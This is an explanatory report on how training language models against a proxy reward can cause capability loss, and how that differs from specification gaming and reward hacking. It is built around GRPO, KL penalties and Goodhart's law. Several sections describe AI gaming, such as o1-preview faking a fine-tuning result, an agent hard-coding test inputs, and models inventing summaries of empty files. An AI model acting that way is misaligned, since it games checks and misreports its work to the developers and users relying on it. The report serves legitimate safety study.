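# Capability loss from optimising a proxy reward, and how it differs from specification gaming

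## Rewards, proxies and what counts as competence

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. Some procedure gives each output a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it after a much longer first phase in which the model learns to predict text. They can seldom compute what they want, such as software that works for its users, so they use a proxy reward, which scores something measurable that usually goes along with it. Hard training on a proxy can teach a system to get the reward without doing the intended task, which is a well-known problem. It might also make the system less able to do the task, which is called capability loss.

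Suppose a company trains a coding model to fix bugs, with a reward of 1 when the repaired program passes its test suite and 0 otherwise. Over the run, the average reward climbs from 0.3 to 0.9. The model may have become very good at fixing bugs, or it may have learned to write code that satisfies those particular tests and nothing else. In the second case, it may still be able to fix bugs properly when it has no access to the tests, or it may have become worse at fixing them than it was before training. The reward curve would look the same in all three cases.

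### What happens in a training step

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and ends up with a sensible rule because sensible switching earned more reward.

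With a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The policy is the model itself, which gives every possible answer some probability. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a prompt. In each training step, the software samples a batch of rollouts, scores them, and slightly changes the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. It then repeats the process with the changed model, often for thousands of steps.

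"Better" needs a yardstick. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, uses a forecast: a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, estimates how much reward to expect, and a rollout counts as good if it beats the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network and used a plain average. The method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The software samples several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's push, its "advantage", is

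advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the coding model makes four attempts at one bug and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the pass is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.433, gives the pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58.

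| Passes out of 4 | Group average | Push on each pass | Push on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

When every attempt passes or every attempt fails, no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Successes are reinforced most strongly when they are rare. With groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, and the same pass-or-fail scoring, a lone pass gets an advantage of +7.9. Some researchers would drop the division by the standard deviation, because it inflates the updates on prompts where nearly all the attempts have the same result. Lambert points out that the hard problems where a single attempt succeeds may be the ones most worth learning from.

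PPO and GRPO also clip the update. Once a token (a word or piece of a word) has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the software collected the batch, that batch stops pushing its probability up. This keeps each step small but doesn't limit the total change over many steps.

This arithmetic uses only the score. If the one passing attempt in four simply returned the exact values that the tests check for, it still receives +1.73. The three attempts that failed without cheating still receive −0.58, even if one of them was a single typo away from a proper fix. The basic form of GRPO also applies this value equally to every token in a rollout, so when an answer happens to be right, any bad steps in it become more likely along with the good ones.

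### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect human judgments about which of two answers is better. They then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and use it to score the rollouts. The reward model's score is a proxy for the raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what is good.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the typical definition given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the one in the answer key and 0 if not. The reward is "verifiable" in the sense that a computer can carry out the check, but a model can pass the check without doing the job properly, or fail it despite doing so. Shang, Strauss and colleagues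 (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, list the usual gaps: checkers for mathematics rarely look at the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the format of an answer, and a set of unit tests (small automatic tests of a program's parts) is always incomplete.

Some newer methods compute a reward from the model's own outputs, without using people or answer keys. For instance, the reward can depend on how often the model's answers agree with one another, although answers that agree can still be wrong.

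Shang and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the ground truth reward, which represents what the developers want (the "true reward" from here on). Training on a proxy relies on the premise that raising the average proxy reward also raises the average true reward. The proxy doesn't have to be perfect for this to hold. In a simplified mathematical model of training, Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in the proxy do almost no damage, especially wrong scores for outputs that the model hardly ever produces. An error can even help. A mediocre answer that the model already gives often can take up probability and stall progress, so a proxy that wrongly scores it low can speed up learning.

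However, the theorem's guarantee about rare outputs covers only a fixed length of training. The probability of the wrongly scored output at the start must be exponentially smaller for longer training, so a loophole that hardly matters in a short run may matter a good deal in a long one. The arithmetic of GRPO also suggests that rare exploits can matter, since it very strongly reinforces a single successful exploit in a large group of failures.

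The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship that has held up well tends to break down once people use it for control. The law comes from monetary policy in the 1970s, when central banks targeted the measures of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily, and those links then failed. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) discusses the troubled British case.

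Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that passing the tests will become a less reliable sign of a good fix as the coding model is trained. It does not predict whether the model's ability to fix bugs will rise, stay the same or fall.

### Holding the model near its starting point

The usual safeguard is to charge the model for moving. The unit of account is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For each possible answer, take the trained model's probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and the starting probability, then add up the results:

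KL = Σ p_trained × ln(p_trained ÷ p_start).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. After some training, it gives A 90% of the time. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed and 0.69, the maximum from an even start, if the model gave A every time.

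The measure depends on the direction of the change. A model that goes from 50:50 to 99:1 has a divergence of 0.64. A model that goes from 99:1 to 50:50 has a divergence of 1.61, because it now often gives an answer that the starting model almost never gave. For a model, narrowing down to one of its existing habits therefore produces less divergence than taking up a new one.

The KL penalty subtracts this quantity, times a constant β, from the reward that the training maximises. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, again from an even start, the best policy with no penalty is to give A always. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 the penalty has little effect and the figure is nearly 100%. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Lambert reports that penalties have become less common since the shift from RLHF to RLVR, and that many recipes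 for training reasoning models now omit them.

The KL divergence does not measure lost skill. If A is a proper bug fix and B a broken one, the move from 50% to 90% is an improvement, with a divergence of 0.37. The divergence is the same if A merely returns the values that pass the tests. The software also normally computes the penalty on the rollouts it samples for training, so a run on bug-fixing prompts does not directly penalise changes in the model's French.

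### Can't, or doesn't

Much of the disagreement about capability loss comes from the ambiguity of "worse at the job". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

Capabilities and propensities behave differently under measurement. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as a hidden quantity that explains success across many tasks, rather than as the score on any one benchmark. The chance of success depends on the gap between the system's capability and the task's difficulty. It is one half when they are equal and rises as capability increases. With a propensity, a system succeeds within a middle range and can fail by having too much or too little. One example in the paper offers a choice between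 $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Both choose badly, even though both may be able to calculate the averages.

Reinforcement learning makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so almost by definition it first changes a model's propensities, or what the model tends to do. We need further evidence to tell whether it also improves or reduces the model's capabilities.

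*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Evaluators can use this account without assuming that language models try in the human sense, because a clear prompt and a task with no shortcut can approximate trying. Capability loss is then a fall in what the system can do under those conditions. Reliable success on such a test shows competence, but failure might only mean that the prompt was poor or that the model has learned to give short answers.

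Competence can mean skill at the trained task or more general ability. *DeepSeekMath* split its benchmarks by whether the reinforcement learning had used questions of that type, counting two sets of mathematics problems as in-domain and everything else as out-of-domain. For the coding model, bug fixing is in-domain, while translation, arithmetic and explaining a program to a beginner are out-of-domain. The model could get better at bug fixing while its general competence falls, even if it exploits no loophole in the tests. A company that measured only bug fixing would miss this decline.

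Suppose the coding model writes worse fixes at the end of its training run. The company can first compare it with the model it started from, using bugs where the model has no access to a test suite and the prompt clearly asks for a general repair. A lower score would be evidence of a real drop in capability. It would not yet be evidence that the proxy caused the drop, because a long run on a flawless reward might have caused the same loss. Testing that requires a second run with an accurate reward and everything else the same. The company can also close the loophole and test the model again. If it immediately goes back to writing good fixes, it had not lost the ability to write them.

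## How capability loss differs from specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as written without bringing about what the designers intended. This widely used definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking.

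The arm lost no skill by doing this, because it had never learned to stack blocks. In many of the well-known cases, the agent likewise starts from random behaviour and finds a trick before it has learned the task. A language model starts reinforcement learning with the skills it picked up while learning to predict text, so it can lose those skills.

Krakovna and colleagues call gaming a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to reach a stated objective. Gaming becomes a problem when someone actually wants the blocks stacked.

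### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea into mathematics. Write J_proxy and J_true for the total reward that a policy earns on average under the proxy and under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A).

In other words, switching from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

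Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such conflict exists among the eight possible cleaning plans, so leaving out the kitchen does no harm.

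That changes once the robot can randomise, because the proxy can then rank a worse robot above a better one. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns a lower proxy reward of 0.9 but a higher true reward of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is usually hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The simplest version of the argument uses a mixture of two policies, one that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. (If there are no such policies, the two rewards already conflict.) Suppose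 a third policy lies 40% of the way from worst to best on the proxy and 60% on the true reward. A coin flip between the best and worst policies lies at 50% on both, so it beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. To rule this out, every policy has to lie at the same point on both scales, which makes the rankings identical.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the list of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The randomised case fits language models better because they sample their words from learned probabilities.

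The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a hackable proxy could mislead training in some cases, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from guaranteed. They also call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it, even though no robot will learn to do that while learning to wash dishes.

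Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser definition that is relative to a starting policy, called the base policy. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which software controls a few of the cars. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but training on it produced cars that blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left everyone on the ramps stuck.

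### Where competence comes in

We can apply all three definitions without knowing what the system can do. Krakovna and colleagues compare an outcome with an intention. Skalse and colleagues compare the rewards of two policies, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare the true reward before and after training. A low true reward could come from a clever exploit or from incompetence.

Suppose the tests used to train the coding model from the previous section are a reasonable proxy, but training on them makes the model forget how to handle programs that do several things at once, which the tests don't cover. If its fixes get worse overall, this is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even if the model never exploited anything. A different model might cheat on a third of its bugs but fix the rest so much better than before that its true reward rises, and this wouldn't count as reward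 hacking under the same definition.

The same ambiguity affects measurements. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining or grouping tables in a database, while hidden tests combined those features. The paper defines reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones and so had larger gaps.

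Some of that is clearly gaming. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a stored table. But an agent that honestly tried to build a database, and wasn't good enough to make the parts work together, would have the same kind of gap. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, so failing them shows that the program is defective, but not whether the cause was gaming or lack of ability.

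Research on a neighbouring problem has treated competence more carefully. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study systems that received correct rewards in training but pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because their definition requires that the system still be capable of the intended task. Their provisional test of capability is whether someone could tune the system to do the task quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch.

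A system has suffered capability loss, in the sense used here, if it could do something before training and can't do it afterwards. The upside-down agent has not, because it had never been able to navigate with a flipped view.

### Training rewards and visible scores

"Reward hacking" is also ambiguous because it often refers to either of two phenomena, which the forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well under the training reward but that the developers would not have wanted. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task, usually one where it can tell from the prompt or the files how its work will be scored. For instance, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview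 changed the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, to imitate fine-tuning.

Exploiting a training reward and cheating on tasks often coincide, as when a coding model learns in training to hard-code test answers and then does so in deployment. They can also occur separately. A reward model that slightly overrates the word "genuinely" will produce a model that overuses it, which exploits the training reward without cheating on any task. Conversely, training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it game tasks even if no reward reinforced that behaviour. So if a finished model cheats, we need to know how it was trained before we can conclude that a faulty reward taught it to.

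In this report's terms, task gaming is specification gaming, and it is reward hacking only if the model learned it because the training reward rewarded it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) likewise studies gaming in finished models, and counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. One of its tests asks a model to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file. The prompt mentions that an automatic check will look only for a correctly formatted answer to every item. A model games the test if it invents a summary and does not mention that the article is missing. Gaming this test has nothing to do with skill at summarising, since nobody can summarise an empty file.

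### A measure of capability loss

Capability loss needs its own measure. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use a simple one. Choose K benchmarks that do not overlap with the training data, score the model on each, and take the average:

C(model) = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_K) ÷ K.

The loss is the average before training minus the average after:

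F = C(starting model) − C(trained model).

A positive F means the model got worse. Suppose the coding model's held-out suite covers arithmetic, translation and explaining programs, with starting scores of 70, 60 and 50. After training, the scores are 70, 45 and 20. The average fell from 60 to 45, so F is 15.

An average can hide a loss on one benchmark, so it is safer to look at each benchmark as well. If the scores had ended at 100, 50 and 30, F would be 0 even though the model had become much worse at explaining programs. The suite also needs clear prompts, so that a new habit of giving short answers isn't counted as a loss.

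F deliberately excludes the skill the company is training. The same subtraction works for that skill, as long as the company closes the loophole before testing.

### Four measures, four kinds of model

Measuring the proxy reward and the true reward, with the loophole open and with it closed, gives four numbers for each model. The table below uses invented scores out of 100 for the coding model. In this example, the proxy reward now combines the test results with a reward model's rating of the written explanation, so style can affect it. The true reward is the share of bugs that the model properly fixes, as judged by careful human review. The model can read the tests while it works only when the loophole is open.

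| Model | Proxy reward | True reward, loophole open | True reward, loophole closed | Held-out suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Games, skills intact | 90 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Loses skill, no gaming | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Games and loses skill | 90 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Changes style only | 40 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The model that games the tests without losing capability properly fixes only 10% of bugs when it can see the tests, because it mostly hard-codes the answers. Without access to the tests, it fixes 30%, the same as before training, so it can still fix bugs.

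The model that loses skill without gaming has become twice as good at fixing bugs, and its fixes are real. It has become worse at translation and at explaining programs, and this decline appears only in the last column.

The model that does both looks identical to the skilled cheat on the first two measures, so even a perfect human review of the work done during training could not tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires closing the loophole and running the held-out suite. The last model has learned to write explanations that the reward model overrates, and is otherwise unchanged.

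Real results will be less clear-cut than this. A model could lose skill at the trained task and its proxy reward could fall as a result, which is at least easy to notice. Training might also improve honest bug fixing for a while before the gaming starts, leaving the score with the loophole closed above 30 but below its peak. The next section covers that rise and fall.

### Was the proxy to blame?

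The table shows whether a model lost skill, but not why. The second run mentioned earlier, with an accurate reward but the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, splits the total loss into two parts:

loss with the proxy = loss with the accurate reward + extra loss from the proxy.

If the accurate-reward run also lowers the held-out suite score from 60 to 45, the proxy didn't cause the drop. If that run ends at 58, training in general caused 2 points of the 15-point drop and the proxy caused the other 13.

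Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this comparison on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. A larger language model acted as the judge and scored answers against written criteria. In the accurate-reward runs, that score was the whole reward. In the flawed runs, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. One set of runs trained the model to follow instructions and another to answer health questions. These are some of the results:

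| Training task | Benchmark | Start | Accurate reward | Bonus for certain words | Bonus for self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | IFBench (instructions) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Arena-Hard (general) | 10.3 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Health | HealthBench (health) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 | 36.1 |
| Health | WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
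| Health | Arena-Hard (general) | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 8.5 |

The HealthBench row shows why both comparisons are necessary. With the bonus for certain words, the model finished at 44.4, which is 3 points below the accurate-reward run but still above its starting score. It improved less under the flawed reward but didn't get worse. With the bonus for self-praise, it finished at 36.1, below both the accurate-reward run and its starting score, so only this result is a candidate for capability loss.

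On WritingBench, the health-trained model's score fell from 4.5 to 4.1 even with the accurate reward, so most of the drop to 4.0 with the word bonus would probably have happened anyway. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 3.3, and about two thirds of that drop seems to come from the flawed reward.

On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising instruction-trained model scored higher than the one trained on the accurate reward, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacking habits happen to earn higher scores from the language model that grades Arena-Hard. If so, a held-out suite can also be gamed, and benchmarks with answers that a program can check are better for measuring capability loss.

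I would not read too much into differences of a few tenths in a single small model. The scores also measure only what the models do by default. A model that fills its answer with self-praise might give much better health advice if told to leave out the praise, so even the fall to 36.1 suggests a loss of capability but does not establish it.

An accurate reward is usually available only in artificial settings. Laidlaw and colleagues could write down the true reward for their traffic simulator, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better. Normal driving scored about −2,300, a policy trained on average speed scored −57,000, and one trained on the true reward scored −900, so the damage clearly came from the proxy. For a language model trained on human preferences, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward when scoring results. They left out the accurate-reward run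 because enough training could hack the larger model too. The comparison is easier in coding, where researchers can remove the loophole. *Steering RL Training* uses a run without the loophole as its baseline for both cheating and performance.

Even a careful control isn't perfectly matched to the flawed run. Under GRPO, a bug changes the model only when some attempts to fix it pass and others fail, and an exploit can produce passes on a bug that every honest attempt fails. The flawed run may therefore change the model more in the same number of steps, so it helps to compare the runs at equal KL divergence as well.

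### Is it only a difference of degree?

A sceptic could argue that gaming and capability loss are early and late stages of the same process. Once the coding model hard-codes every answer, it no longer practises fixing bugs. When honest attempts fail and cheats succeed, training makes honest attempts less likely, and later updates may weaken a skill that nothing in the training maintains. Krakovna and colleagues compare gaming to a student who copies homework instead of learning the material, and such a student does end up knowing less.

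The sceptic is right that specification gaming can lead to capability loss, and a later section covers experiments in which cheating displaces solving. But the two can also vary separately. Suppose the coding model cheats on every bug after both 2,000 and 5,000 training steps. With the loophole closed, it fixes 30% of bugs at the earlier point and 15% at the later one, so its skill has halved even though it cheats just as often.

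In at least one set of tests, closing loopholes did not lower performance. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives language models tasks involving tools, and closing loopholes in them cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success stayed at about 83%. The models seldom cheated to begin with, so this is weak evidence about a model that cheats all the time.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a small model trained on mathematics problems with hints in the prompt learned to copy the hints, and failed when the researchers removed or replaced them. This failure alone doesn't show that the model lost a capability, because it may have been unable to solve those problems before training. Replacing the hint with a wrong one mainly tests the habit of copying, since the model may copy it even if it could solve the problem. Removing the hint comes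 closer to testing the skill.

A model might also keep looking for a loophole that has been closed, and so fail at a task it could do. A low score after the loophole is closed is therefore a reason to run the recovery tests described later in the report, which check whether the skill returns quickly.

### Why the difference matters

The two problems need different remedies. Fixing the tests stops the coding model from hard-coding answers, but it won't restore forgotten translation skills. Monitoring for cheating won't detect that loss either.

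As systems improve, the risk of specification gaming may also rise while the risk of capability loss falls. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that gaming rose by 32% to 170%. This was partly because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat.

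More capable models don't always game more. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, found less cheating in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, although these models may still cheat on harder problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. If models cheat mainly on tasks they find difficult, capability loss could increase gaming by making more tasks difficult for them.

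Capability loss limits what a system can do, including the harm it can do on purpose. The forum post *2-D Robustness* argues that we might sometimes prefer a system that gets totally confused in a new situation to one that stays competent while pursuing the wrong objective. Similarly, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a planning system with the wrong goal can pursue it more effectively if it understands the world better. But a model that has become worse at answering health questions is still dangerous to anyone who relies on it, whatever its goals.

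## Why true performance rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised

Training on an imperfect reward often improves true performance at first. The coding model might get better at fixing bugs over its first thousand steps and then get worse, while its pass rate on the tests rises throughout. Over-optimisation means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. A model past that point can still be much better than it was before training, so it matters whether a result compares the model with its peak or with its starting point.

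### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values and limited resources to spread among them. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values, in which no attribute can fall below zero.

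| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting level | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises by 4 over the first 8 points of proxy reward but falls by almost 2 over the last 0.14 points, because removing the remaining diversity and well-being frees hardly any attention for the rest.

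Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation of the proxy converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy covers, and score higher.

They also prove that the loss can be unlimited under two conditions. The first, called compactness, is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. This typically holds when each attribute gives diminishing returns on the resources it uses. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. True utility then ends up below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. In the table, the floor of zero stops the damage at 14.14.

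Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, the proxy counts only happiness, and the resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. Optimisation always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if both start at 3 (utility 6) but a gain if both start at 2 (utility 4). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the proxy leaves people worse off. It also excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things get.

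Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this holds, optimising the proxy to the limit leaves things worse than at the start. Suppose, for the coding model, that no pass rate could make up for code that nobody can read. Training to the limit on tests alone would then produce worse code than no training, provided that readability and passing the tests compete for a limited resource.

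This result describes the limit of optimisation, and Neth is clear that it does not show how soon the decline begins. Real training runs stop before that limit, often long before it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can guarantee improvement by regularly switching the proxy to the attributes that matter most at that moment, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast. Neth objects that this requires measuring the same attributes that people left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure.

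### Effort moves to what is measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a worker with several tasks shifts effort towards those that the employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between passing tests and writing readable code, which its developers value equally. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less. An even split gives the highest total quality, 4.47. Now suppose the agent gives two thirds of its weight to the reward, which covers only the tests, and one third to what the developers want. Readability then counts a third as much as passing tests, so the agent spends 9 units on tests and 1 on readability, and total quality drops to 4.

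Wang and Huang define the distortion index as the weight that drives behaviour divided by the weight the developers would choose. In this example it is 1 for tests and one third for readability. They suggest estimating it for each quality before deployment to predict which ones the agent will neglect.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can each pair of tools. If every pair matters, 4 tools give 10 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who write three checks per tool can cover all 10 in the first case but only 6% in the second.

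A single judge grading the whole result would cause no distortion if it accurately reported the developers' objective, which is also a single number in Wang and Huang's model. Their objection that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge, is therefore unconvincing. The distortion depends on whether the judge notices bad combinations of tools, which may well get harder as the number of tools grows.

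In this theory, the shortfall is relative to the ideal split of effort, so the agent might still write better code than it did before training. The agent neglects readability but keeps the skill, because the relation between effort and quality never changes. An agent that spends 1 unit of effort on readability today could spend 5 tomorrow and write code as readable as ever.

### Running into a wall

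*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) gives a geometric explanation. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction get more of that reward.

Suppose an employer wants a walker in a walled field to go north-east, but tells them only to go north. The proxy reward is progress north, and the true reward is progress north-east. Walking due north increases both until the walker reaches a wall that runs two metres west for every metre north. Following the wall still takes the walker north, so the proxy reward keeps rising. But the true reward falls, because the walker now loses more ground to the east than they gain to the north.

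True reward starts to fall because optimisation runs into the boundaries of what policies can achieve. Away from those boundaries, steepest ascent on the proxy also raises the true reward, as long as the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. The ascent changes direction at each boundary it reaches, and any of these turns might be the one that starts lowering the true reward.

This gives a rule for stopping. If the developers know that the true direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy, they should stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its value in open ground. Along the wall, the walker gains 0.45 metres of north per metre walked. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so the walker should stop at the wall. If θ is 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so the walker should carry on, because following the wall still makes some progress in any direction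 within 20 degrees of north.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, though that figure depends on their mix of environments and rewards. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might start to fall. For a language model, developers would also have to find a reliable value of θ, and the guarantee fails if their value is too low.

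### When the rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether the KL penalty described earlier leads to any gain in true reward. It treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and the answer depends on how rare very large errors are.

Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially as they get bigger. Suppose the chance of an error above size t is 1 in t³, so an error above 100 has a one-in-a-million chance. A model that produces outputs with such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least about 1 point, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.08. If it instead produces errors above 10,000, but only 0.01% of the time, it gains the same point with a divergence of 0.002. The divergence needed to gain a point falls towards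 zero as the errors get more extreme. If the probability shrank exponentially, as e^−t, the two strategies would require divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so producing more extreme errors would not reduce the divergence needed.

Nearly all of this model's answers are the same as before, so its true reward has hardly changed. Therefore no KL penalty, however strict, can rule out a policy with an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement, though training may not find one. Capping the reward also removes the problem. A pass-or-fail check like the coding model's never gives a reward above 1, although the model can still cheat on it in ordinary ways.

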